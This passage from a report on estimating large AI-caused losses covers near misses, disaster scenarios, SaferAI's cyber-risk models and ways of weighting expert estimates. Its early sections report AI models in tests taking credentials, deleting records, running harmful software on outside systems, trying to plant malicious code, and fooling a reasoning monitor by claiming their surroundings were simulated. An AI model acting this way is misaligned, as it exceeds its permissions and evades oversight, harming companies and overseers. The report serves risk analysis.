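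The known consequences were small. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of a company's data, and Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. In another case, harmful software ran on 15 outside systems. AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting real-world harm. The Anthropic cases count as incidents because they did some harm, but they are at most near misses for losses above $100 million.

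In AISI's most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer refused it. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. But even if the maintainer had accepted the code, it would have caused a $100 million loss only if many organisations had installed it before anyone noticed and it had then done expensive damage.

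If the chances of these three steps were 30%, 10% and 5% (invented figures), their product would be 0.15%. If each chance could be three times higher or lower, the product could be anywhere from about 0.006% to 4%. If we count OpenAI's one case, Anthropic's four and AISI's one as six near misses, each with the same probability of becoming a disaster, the expected number of disasters would be between 0.0003 and 0.24, a range so wide that it is of little use for setting an insurance premium.

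The last step depends heavily on who is directing the model. Anthropic found no sign in its cases that the models had goals beyond the exercise, so the models had little reason to cause more damage than the exercise seemed to require. A criminal with the same access might have strong reasons to cause more damage.

### Whether tests represent ordinary use

The tests differed from ordinary use in ways that made incidents more likely. The testers asked the models to carry out cyberattacks and switched off safeguards that normally block such attacks. Anthropic also wrongly told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It found that the cyber safeguards of one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

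Even among tests, the rate depends greatly on the set-up. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to an intrusion, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and its test included some tasks that misconfiguration had made harder. Multiplying either rate by the number of times people use AI would give a meaningless estimate of how many incidents occur in ordinary use.

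The tests are still relevant. Nuclear analysts also count faults found during scheduled testing, because a generator that fails a test would probably have failed in an emergency. They then multiply by the chance of an emergency while the fault lasted. The equivalent for AI would be to estimate how often a capable model has open internet access, a harmful or badly specified task and no working safeguards. The calculation would give each safeguard in a released product some probability of failure, even if that safeguard would have worked in three past cases.

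Testing is also part of AI use. These models acted on the real internet, so any disaster they caused during a test would have been real. AISI warns that harm can come from agents in internal research or other settings with privileged access, as well as from misuse of public products. An estimate for all AI use should include the risk from testing, even if the events are weak evidence about ordinary customers.

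The conditions that produce near misses are also changing. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, the model originally involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the improvement may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic and AISI have also tightened their controls since the summer. Last year's precursors may therefore overstate next year's risk, as with reactors after Three Mile Island, unless more capable models offset the improvement.

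### Near misses appear where people look

Anthropic found its first three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. A developer that has never searched can report zero near misses, so comparing developers by their number of disclosures is unreliable and may even reward carelessness.

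The nuclear industry's approach is to make reporting compulsory and keep the criteria stable. Every American plant has resident inspectors who would readily notice a missing report, and Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions a similar US law that requires carmakers to report consumer complaints and warranty claims, with civil penalties of up to $15 million for failing to do so. Even good reporting is not enough if the criteria change. Sattison warns against reading overall risk trends from the NRC's reports up to 1997 because the selection rules and models had changed so much.

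Sampling AI transcripts consistently would help more than collecting more anecdotes about near misses. Developers could search the same share of transcripts every month, using the same method, and publish how many they searched and how many near misses they found. Estimators could then correct for near misses the search didn't find in the same way they correct for unrecorded incidents.

### Double counting

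The simplest form of double counting comes from the choice of what to count as one near miss. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions but says they were "not separate incidents", and the AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists them as one incident. If each near miss had a 2% chance of becoming a disaster, counting 19 would imply 0.38 expected disasters, while counting one would imply 0.02. Counting the actions separately makes sense only if each had its own chance of leading to disaster, given that the others had not.

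A less obvious form of double counting can arise even when every event is distinct. Suppose a plant loses its main power twice a year and its backup generator is out of order 1% of the time. An analyst could count the two power losses, each with a 1% chance that the backup is out of order, and correctly estimate that the plant loses both 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 times a year. The analyst could also count the 3.65 days a year when the backup is out of order and get the same answer, because the chance of a power loss in that time is about 0.02. Adding the two estimates gives 0.04, twice the true rate, because both describe the same possible accident.

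The NRC has rules against some of this double counting. When an event involves both an upset and faulty equipment, its analysts use the higher of the two probabilities rather than their sum. Its plant models already allow for the average time that equipment is out for maintenance, so analysts who include an actual outage must remove that allowance. These rules don't remove the overlap between separate events, so a sum over many precursors is safer to use as an index of risk than as a forecast.

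Near misses can also overlap with actual disasters. The NRC leaves Three Mile Island off its list of significant precursors because the core was actually damaged. In the invented example, adding the 0.16 a year from near misses to the 0.33 a year from the recorded loss would be wrong, because both are estimates of the same rate.

The loss can instead help choose between the two estimates from near misses. If all 3 exposure-years had 8 near misses each, the probability of exactly one disaster is 30% at a rate of 0.16 per exposure-year and 4.6% at 0.016. The loss therefore favours the higher rate by about 6.5 to 1. This comparison is valid only if the expert proposed 2% and 0.2% without considering the loss. Otherwise the loss counts twice, once in the expert's judgement and again in the calculation.

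### Hindsight and linked failures

*Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) defines a precursor as an event that would have led to serious harm if a few conditions had been slightly different. By that standard, nearly every accident has a precursor. It is easy to find afterwards, but at the time it may have looked like many other events that caused no harm. The best protection against this hindsight bias is to set the screening rules and the model before the event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has a second analyst check each evaluation and gives the plant's operator 30 days to comment on every precursor.

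People can also draw the opposite lesson from a near miss, that the safeguards worked. The Bayesian literature on precursors, to which Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh contributed an early article in 1990, offers a way to weigh both readings. A near miss is evidence about how often dangerous situations arise and also about how often they end in disaster. Suppose an expert thinks the chance that a dangerous situation ends in disaster is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%, an average of 1.1%. Eight near misses in a year without a disaster lower that average only to about 1.03%. The expert's estimate of the disaster rate should therefore fall very slightly if they had expected eight near misses that year, but rise if they had expected two, because dangerous situations are far more common than they thought. It would take about 165 near misses without a disaster to favour 0.2% over 2% by 20 to 1.

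Near misses are especially useful for finding safeguards that fail together. *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies in precursor data*, by Bier and Yi (1995), addresses this problem, and *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) points out that a safety system's chance of failure will generally differ between normal conditions and an accident. Anthropic found an example when it tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the one in which harmful software ran on 15 systems, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. If a model acts harmfully in 1% of runs and a monitor misses 5% of harmful actions (both figures invented), an analyst who assumes independence will estimate that 0.05% of runs involve undetected harm. If the reasoning that leads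 the model to act harmfully always misleads the monitor too, the true figure is 1%, which is 20 times as high.

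## Writing disaster scenarios that can be given numbers

Near misses are little help in estimating disasters that nobody has come close to yet, so estimators write scenarios for these. Each scenario is a specified chain of events ending in harm, and experts estimate its frequency and severity. This at least gets the experts to estimate the same thing. Two experts asked only how often AI will cause a $10 billion loss may imagine completely different disasters.

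### What a scenario has to contain

The US Treasury makes insurers work through a fictional terrorist attack every year as part of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, through which the government shares the cost of very large terrorism losses. Each year's questionnaire has had a new scenario (Federal Register, 2026). Small insurers don't have to answer the questions about it (InsuranceNewsNet, *2024 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call*, 2024).

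*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of these scenarios. At 11 a.m. on Tuesday 19 September 2023, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes in Atlanta, and a light wind carries the caesium about 10 kilometres north-east. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amounts of explosive and caesium, and the neighbourhoods the caesium passes over. Insurers have to estimate what they would pay for property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation.

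With this much detail, an insurer can look up which customers have buildings in the area and what it has promised to pay them. But the Treasury asks only for the losses, not for the likelihood of the attack. The scenario would be a poor basis for estimating likelihood because it leaves out who built the bomb and how they got the caesium. To estimate a frequency, experts need to know who acts and what steps lead to the harm. For an AI scenario, they also need to know which system is involved and what it has access to.

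| Part | Treasury scenario | Invented AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Not stated | A criminal group |
| System | None | An AI coding agent without safeguards |
| Steps | A bomb explodes and wind spreads the caesium | The group breaks into a maker of accounting software, hides malicious code in an update, and the code destroys customers' records |
| Place | A street corner in Atlanta and the area downwind | 40,000 companies in the US and Europe |
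| Time | 11 a.m. on a Tuesday | Two working days in April |
| Loss categories | Property, business interruption, workers' compensation | Lost business, recovery costs, legal claims |

The loss in the invented scenario exceeds $10 billion if the 40,000 companies lose more than $250,000 each on average. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the Treasury could choose an AI-enabled attack for one of its annual scenarios, to draw insurers' attention to such risks. This would be cheap and would produce loss estimates from insurers, which know their own contracts, but not an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

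### SaferAI's method

The research organisation SaferAI has developed a method for estimating both frequency and loss. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

The first step is to choose the scenarios. The researchers classified cyberattacks by actor (from hobbyists to the most capable states), target and type of attack, which gives 560 possible combinations. They removed unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and attacks in which AI would make little difference, and favoured attacks common in the past. They ended up with nine scenarios.

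The second step is to split each scenario into four factors:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

The chance of success is the most complicated factor, so the researchers split it again into the stages of an attack, using a standard catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. The overall chance depends on how the stages combine. Suppose a phishing email gets attackers into a network 10% of the time and a software flaw works 20% of the time, independently. If the attackers need both to work, their chance is 2%. If they can try both and need only one, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%. If they can try only one and choose at random, it is 15%.

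Splitting a scenario into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate, but the experts may each picture a different mechanism for each step. Murray and colleagues warn that the combined numbers may then not describe any attack that could really happen.

Third, the researchers estimate every factor as it would be without AI, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review. To check whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and he might have missed smaller errors.

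The fourth step is to choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, for each factor. The cyber models used Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor's value, assuming that attackers have full access to an AI and that a given task is the hardest it can solve. Asking about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve from benchmark score to risk, so when a better AI comes out, researchers can update the estimate without another round of interviews.

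Putting numbers on a scenario takes a lot of work and depends heavily on judgement. A single ransomware scenario had ten factors, so each expert had to provide 50 estimates, each with a range and reasons. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI deceives people, so the experts had to guess how well an AI that solves a given hacking puzzle would write a phishing email.

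### Combining the factors in a Bayesian network

The last step is to combine the estimates in a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how uncertain quantities depend on each other. Each quantity is a node. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first, and the arrows may never form a loop. The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents, and each node comes with its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete outcome is the product over all the nodes:

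P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Observing one node can change the probabilities at the others, so the network can update experts' priors as evidence arrives. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for AI risk partly for this reason. Jackson and colleagues describe two main drawbacks. Bayesian networks can't directly represent feedback, such as defenders reacting to attacks, and the number of probabilities a node needs grows exponentially with its number of parents. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no parents needs 8 probabilities, while one with ten needs 1,024.

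In SaferAI's networks, the factors depend on benchmark scores, and each stage of an attack also depends on the stage before it. A computer repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and calculates the loss. Drawing all the values from one expert keeps a pessimist's high estimates together in the same calculation. This is one of several ways to combine experts' answers.

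### What the nine models produced

Expected losses were higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and the increase was largest for phishing by hobbyists. With an AI that could solve every benchmark task, expected losses were higher still. Murray and colleagues found no single factor that explained the increases across scenarios, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

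Expected losses fell in two scenarios: ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states. The nine human experts had worked only on ransomware against small companies, so for the other scenarios the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The model's explanation was that the AI tools of the time would get in a skilled attacker's way. Its uncertainty ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline. This cut off the highest values and lowered the average, so part of the apparent fall came from the shape of the ranges.

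On the scenario that people and the language model both estimated, their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the loss per attack, the model's estimates were up to 70% lower than people's. People also predicted a much larger increase in total losses, in some cases more than ten times the model's. The calculation multiplies four factors, three of which are quantities, and making each of those three 54% lower reduces the product tenfold.

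The model sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI, even though its instructions specified that this AI could also do all the easier tasks. Experts made mistakes too. One gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently having ignored the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth. The model's narrow ranges are a particular problem for estimating very large losses, because the people's distributions had heavier tails as the hypothetical AI became more capable and the model's did not. Jackson and colleagues also think it is circular to ask language models to estimate the danger of systems like themselves.

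### From expected losses to losses above $10 billion

SaferAI's main output is an expected annual loss, which does not show how often a loss will exceed $10 billion. An expected loss of $100 million a year could mean a $100 million loss every year or a $10 billion loss once a century. The experts' ranges express uncertainty about the average loss, not how much individual losses vary. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this approach probably underestimates the total risk when losses are heavy-tailed, and recommend modelling the tail separately.

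An estimator can partly solve this by replacing the loss per success with the chance that a successful attack costs more than $10 billion. In the invented scenario, suppose five groups make two attempts a year each. The group breaks into the software company in 20% of attempts, then gets its code into an update 20% of the time. Enough customers install the update 10% of the time, and the damage then exceeds $10 billion 10% of the time. The frequency is

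5 × 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.004 a year,

or once in 250 years. This one scenario is already more frequent than the 0.0033 a year that resulted from assuming that one in a hundred losses above $100 million exceeds $10 billion. The total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so at least one of the invented figures must be wrong. Scenarios are useful for exposing contradictions like this.

The estimator can also check the early steps against records. The scenario implies two successful break-ins a year at software companies of this kind. If investigators find twenty a year, the estimator should revise the first two factors before considering the $10 billion losses.

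### Separating the writers from the underwriters

SaferAI favours attacks that have been common in the past, so its method may miss new kinds of disaster. Carpenter and colleagues are more concerned with these new kinds, and divide possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. The aim of "dark speculation" is to imagine more catastrophes before they happen.

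One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who decide what risks an insurer will take and at what price, estimates how often it would happen and how much it would cost. The first team combines these figures with estimates for events that have happened, publishes the result and starts another story.

Having underwriters, rather than the writers, estimate a scenario's frequency is meant to control exaggeration. A writer's job is to come up with something terrible, and after a month on a scenario, the writer may find it hard to call it nearly impossible. An underwriter can accept that the scenario describes an enormous loss and still give it a frequency close to zero. This seems sensible, though underwriters have had no more feedback on their estimates of AI catastrophes than anyone else.

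If λ is the frequency of a type of event and ξ is its average loss, the estimate of expected annual losses from catastrophes is

(λ × ξ for observed events) + (λ × ξ for imagined events).

Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who relies on history and counts only a share π of the imagined losses. That estimate is lower by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where λ is the frequency of the imagined events and ξ is their average loss. Suppose the underwriters give an imagined catastrophe a frequency of 0.004 a year and an average loss of $20 billion, so the expected loss is $80 million a year. An analyst who counts a tenth of this estimates $8 million, which is $72 million less.

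However, this comparison treats the underwriters' estimate as correct. If the true expected loss is $20 million a year, the underwriters are $60 million too high and the analyst is only $12 million too low. Ignoring a scenario is more accurate than including it whenever the underwriters overstate its expected loss by more than a factor of two. Experts can disagree about such frequencies by a factor of a hundred, so an overstatement that large could easily happen. Carpenter and colleagues consider overanxious estimates, but argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. That is true for discovering risks and finding ways to prevent them, but not generally for estimating their size.

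The mathematics also assumes that the loss distribution has a finite average and a moment-generating function. The second assumption excludes even the lognormal distribution, but this matters little here because the formula for the analyst's shortfall needs only a finite average. If the tail is heavy enough, the average is infinite and the comparison is no longer valid. The frequency of losses above $10 billion is still well defined in that case, so it is safer to ask underwriters for that frequency.

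Organisations lose staff and files, so a scenario can be forgotten even after someone has written it down, and the written version may not contain everything an underwriter needs. AI scenarios also go out of date, because a new safeguard or capability can make last year's frequency estimate useless even if everyone remembers the scenario. If a team writes 10 scenarios a year and a fifth of its collection becomes unusable every year, the collection will stop growing at 50, when the team loses as many scenarios as it adds. So the team has to spend time revising old scenarios as well as writing new ones.

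Publishing the scenarios also carries risks. Carpenter and colleagues point out that criminals could learn from them, and that a misaligned AI system might choose a harmful action that its overseers had not imagined. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

### Overlapping and missing scenarios

An estimator can add up the frequencies of several scenarios only if no event belongs to more than one of them. Suppose a second invented scenario, in which criminals use AI to extort more than $10 billion from small businesses, has a frequency of 0.003 a year. If a third of these events would start with the same accounting update, the first scenario already includes them, and the total is 0.004 + 0.003 − 0.001 = 0.006 a year. The estimator can avoid double counting with a rule that assigns each event to one scenario, for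 example by the first system the attackers break into.

Double counting within a scenario has the opposite effect. If experts have already allowed for the risk of detection in every stage of an attack, adding a separate "avoid detection" stage makes the attack look less likely than it is. SaferAI sometimes left this stage out for that reason.

Missing scenarios are harder to deal with. Adding up only the written scenarios gives all the others a frequency of zero. Bayesian networks can include a "leak", the probability that the outcome happens through a path nobody has modelled. With a leak of 5%, the 28% chance of getting into a network by email or software flaw becomes 1 − 0.95 × 0.72, or about 32%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, but acknowledged that they had not included every path.

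Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested treating many current estimates as lower bounds for this reason. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high or help compare two precautions, but it can't show that a system is safe enough. An estimate may not even be a lower bound if the frequencies of the included scenarios are wrong, because exaggerating one scenario can add more to the total than omitting another removes.

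To estimate how much is missing, two teams could write scenarios separately and compare their lists, as with two incident databases, though both teams will also tend to miss the same disasters. The estimator could also check how many of the large losses since an old list of scenarios was written were on that list. If it included six out of ten, the estimator might multiply the total frequency by 10/6. But there would be few losses to check, and the largest could well be the ones that nobody thought of.

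### Vivid details

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because every event that matches the longer story also matches the shorter one. People often judge the more detailed story to be more probable, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. "Criminals bribe an engineer and use AI to corrupt an accounting update" may sound likelier than "criminals use AI to corrupt an accounting update", because the bribe helps us picture how it could happen. This is a risk for dark speculation, which depends on detailed stories. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that writers may favour events that are dramatic or resemble what they already know.

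Taking the details literally causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. The chance of a radioactive car bomb at that corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on that Tuesday was practically zero, and so is the combined chance of a thousand equally specific scenarios. Underwriters should estimate the frequency of the whole class of events the scenario represents, such as radioactive bombs in large American cities, preferably before they read the story. They can then use several detailed versions to estimate what share of events in the class would cause more than $10 billion in losses.

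### Long chains of steps

Long chains of steps can make a disaster look too unlikely. If each of five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of completing all five is only 33%, so a writer can lower the estimate just by describing more steps. But some of those steps may be unnecessary, or attackers who fail at one may try another way.

Multiplying the average chances of the steps is also wrong if the same thing makes several of them easier. Suppose the attackers in the invented scenario are equally likely to have a strong AI or an ordinary one. With the strong AI, the chance of each of the four steps is 1.5 times its average, and with the ordinary one it is half its average. The average chances are still 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%. But the chance of completing all four is now

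½ × (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.15) + ½ × (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05) = 0.001,

compared with 0.0004 if the steps were independent. With ten attempts a year, the disaster happens about once in 98 years instead of once in 250. If there were ten steps with the same pattern, assuming independence would make the estimate 29 times too low.

A Bayesian network solves this problem by using one node for the AI's strength, with an arrow to each step. This is less practical when there are many shared causes. Jackson and colleagues note that five factors form ten pairs that could be related, and ten factors form 45. They also note that most current models assume the factors are independent. SaferAI's models include some of these links but omit others. For example, more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, but the models leave out this link.

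SaferAI also asks experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. This works if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones, and if the experts account for those successes in their estimates. In the invented scenario, a successful break-in raises the chance that the attackers have the strong AI from 50% to 75%, so the chance of the second step rises from 20% to 25%. After two successes, the strong AI is 90% likely, and the chance of the third step is 14%, compared with the 10% an expert would give if they ignored the earlier successes.

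## Collecting and weighting expert estimates

Splitting a disaster into steps gives experts easier questions, but an analyst still has to collect and combine their answers. Two analysts who interview the same experts can estimate frequencies that differ by a factor of five just because they average the answers differently.

### What to ask

Few experts can give a tail index, which sets how fast probability falls as losses grow, or the variance of a prior. It is better to ask them how often losses will exceed a given level and calculate both quantities from their answers.

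Asking experts for quantiles is also better than asking for a single number. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the 5% quantile, an even chance of being below the median, and a 95% chance of being below the 95% quantile. In the invented example, an expert might give 0.03, 0.3 and 3 as these quantiles for the yearly rate of losses above $100 million. A lognormal distribution that fits these answers peaks at 0.04 a year and has a median of 0.3 and a mean of 0.8, so an expert asked only for a "best guess" could reasonably give any of the three. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) advises against asking for best guesses alone, partly because of this ambiguity.

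Experts also need to know whether they are estimating the loss from a single event or the total for a year. In their Delphi study of 24 AI risks, Saeri and colleagues first planned to call financial losses above $10 billion catastrophic. After a pilot, they raised the threshold to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Many small frauds can add up to a yearly total of that size without any single event causing a $10 billion loss. The change also left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, because the level below catastrophic still ended at $10 billion.

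### Delphi and IDEA

Anonymity in a Delphi study makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and sharing reasons between rounds exposes misunderstandings about definitions. But the experts may still disagree at the end. After three rounds, the experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, which is what anyone estimating very large losses most needs to know.

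The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) puts a discussion between two private estimates. Each expert researches the question, then gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are, as a percentage, that the true value lies between the limits. Asking for the limits first makes experts less likely to settle on a number and add a little on either side. A facilitator then shows everyone the anonymised answers, and the experts discuss them, mainly to check whether they understood the question the same way and know the same evidence. They don't have to reach agreement before answering again in private. The analyst then converts the ranges to a common confidence level and averages them.

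### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA studies often give every expert the same weight. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers when they respond, but the analyst does or soon will. Scientists have used the model for nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

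Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every test question. These quantiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for the score. With N questions, let sₖ be the share of true values that fell in bin k and pₖ the share that should have. Then

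T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get a T at least as large as the one observed. Analysts calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first expert, the four bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values, so T is 0.89 and the calibration score is 0.83. The second expert is overconfident, and the bins contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so T is 15 and the score is 0.0018, about 460 times lower.

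The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that includes every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If bin k takes up a share rₖ of this range, the expert's information on the question is

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ),

and the score is the average over all the questions. An expert who treats every value in the range as equally likely scores zero. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the expert's 90% ranges, according to Cooke and colleagues.

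An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions and chooses the cut-off that gives this average the best score on the test questions. Calibration affects the weights most because it varies so much. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. One or two experts usually end up with nearly all the weight.

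### Whether the weights help

Most experts do badly on the test questions. When Calleo recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies, 75% of the scores were below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting the claim that an expert is calibrated. Experts also seem to differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel and found that performance in the real panels varied far more than chance could plausibly explain.

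This does not prove that weighting improves predictions. Performance weights should do well on the questions used to set them, so a fair test needs other questions. *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008) raised this issue and gave a preliminary analysis of 14 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of them, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng then found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant one when they expanded the set to 40.

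Colson and Cooke object that these tests were unfair to performance weights because they removed one question at a time. Removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in predicting its answer. They instead set the weights on 80% of the questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

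These tests compared methods by the product of their calibration and information scores, and performance weights won because they scored higher on information. On questions not used to set the weights, performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this loss of calibration modest and acceptable in return for much narrower ranges. That may suit an engineer, but it is less attractive for estimating rare disasters, because a range that is too narrow will tend to leave out the worst cases.

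Cooke and colleagues also measured how far the predictions were from the truth. The most common method, averaging the experts' medians, had a typical error 1.46 times as large as averaging their distributions with equal weights and taking the median, and 1.65 times as large as doing the same with performance weights. Errors with equal weights were therefore only about 13% larger than with performance weights (1.65/1.46). Most of the improvement came from asking experts for full ranges and averaging the distributions, which requires no test questions.

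Clemen also asked whether the weights encourage experts to answer each question honestly. Colson and Cooke reply that honesty maximises an expert's expected score in the long run. But a typical study has about ten test questions, too few to count as a long run. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

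Less extreme weights may be a good compromise. In Calleo's simulations, performance weights without an optimised cut-off had prediction errors 13% to 19% lower than equal weights, while those with the cut-off did little or no better than equal weights. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) tested a Bayesian alternative on an older set of 45 studies. On most questions, the Bayesian method predicted the answers better than both equal weights and Cooke's method.

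For AI disasters, the main difficulty is finding suitable test questions. Questions about AI progress are easy to write, but one surprise can affect all the answers. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI systems went on to achieve on four benchmarks, and domain experts gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A forecaster who got all four wrong may have made a single mistake about the speed of progress. Calleo estimated that, in three studies whose questions shared causes like this, the 18 to 21 questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. These estimates depend heavily on how one models the connections between questions.

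### Experts who make the same mistakes

Experts can be related in the same way as questions. If they read the same papers and go to the same conferences, their errors will tend to point in the same direction, and averaging will not cancel them. Suppose M experts have equally large errors and every pair of experts has a correlation of r between their errors. If σ² is the variance of one expert's error, the variance of the average is

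σ² × (1 + (M − 1)r) / M.

With n independent experts it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

n = M / (1 + (M − 1)r).

Four experts with a correlation of 0.6 count as 4/2.8, or about 1.4 independent experts. Adding more experts with the same correlation hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent experts can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

A fifth expert from the same circle would raise the effective number of experts from 1.43 to 1.47. A fifth expert with equally large but independent errors could raise it to 2.43, if the analyst gave that expert 41% of the weight. So a panel of AI researchers may benefit more from adding one fraud investigator or reinsurer than from adding ten more AI researchers.

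The correlation r has to describe the experts' errors rather than their answers, because experts also agree when they are all right. Analysts can measure it on test questions, and Cooke and colleagues mention earlier research that found large error correlations in very few experts. Nobody knows the experts' errors for $10 billion AI losses, so any value of r there is a judgement. It could well be higher than on test questions, since all the experts have the same few incidents to learn from.

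### Ways of averaging

Suppose one expert gives a disaster a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 10%. The arithmetic mean of the two estimates is about 5%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 1%.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if the experts have rival theories and we don't know which one is right. In section one's example, one expert thinks a $10 billion loss happens once every 30 years and another thinks once every 3,000. If each is equally likely to be right, the expected frequency is (1/30 + 1/3,000)/2 = 0.017 a year, or once in 59 years. The geometric mean is once in 300 years. An insurer covering the loss would expect to pay about $168 million a year using the arithmetic mean and $33 million using the geometric mean. If it charged $33 million a year for each of many risks like this, it would eventually go bankrupt.

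The geometric mean makes sense if the experts are all estimating the same probability and their errors are random factors, so that an estimate ten times too high is as likely as one ten times too low. It also limits the influence of one extreme answer. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 10%, the arithmetic mean is 1.1%, while the geometric mean is 0.16%. But a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other estimates.

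When experts give whole distributions, geometric averaging has another advantage. Updating each expert's distribution on new evidence and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then updating, a property its supporters call "externally Bayesian". But geometric averaging concentrates probability where the experts agree, so it can be overconfident when they disagree.

Averaging the experts' quantiles is worse than averaging their distributions. Cooke and colleagues imagine two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely. Averaging the distributions arithmetically spreads the probability across both experts' ranges. Averaged quantiles failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined.

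The arithmetic mean seems the better default for combining conflicting estimates of AI disaster risk. Groups of forecasters differ systematically, which suggests that their disagreement comes more from rival theories than from random error. Reporting the geometric mean as well would show readers how much the combined estimate depends on the choice of mean.

### Experts on pipe breaks

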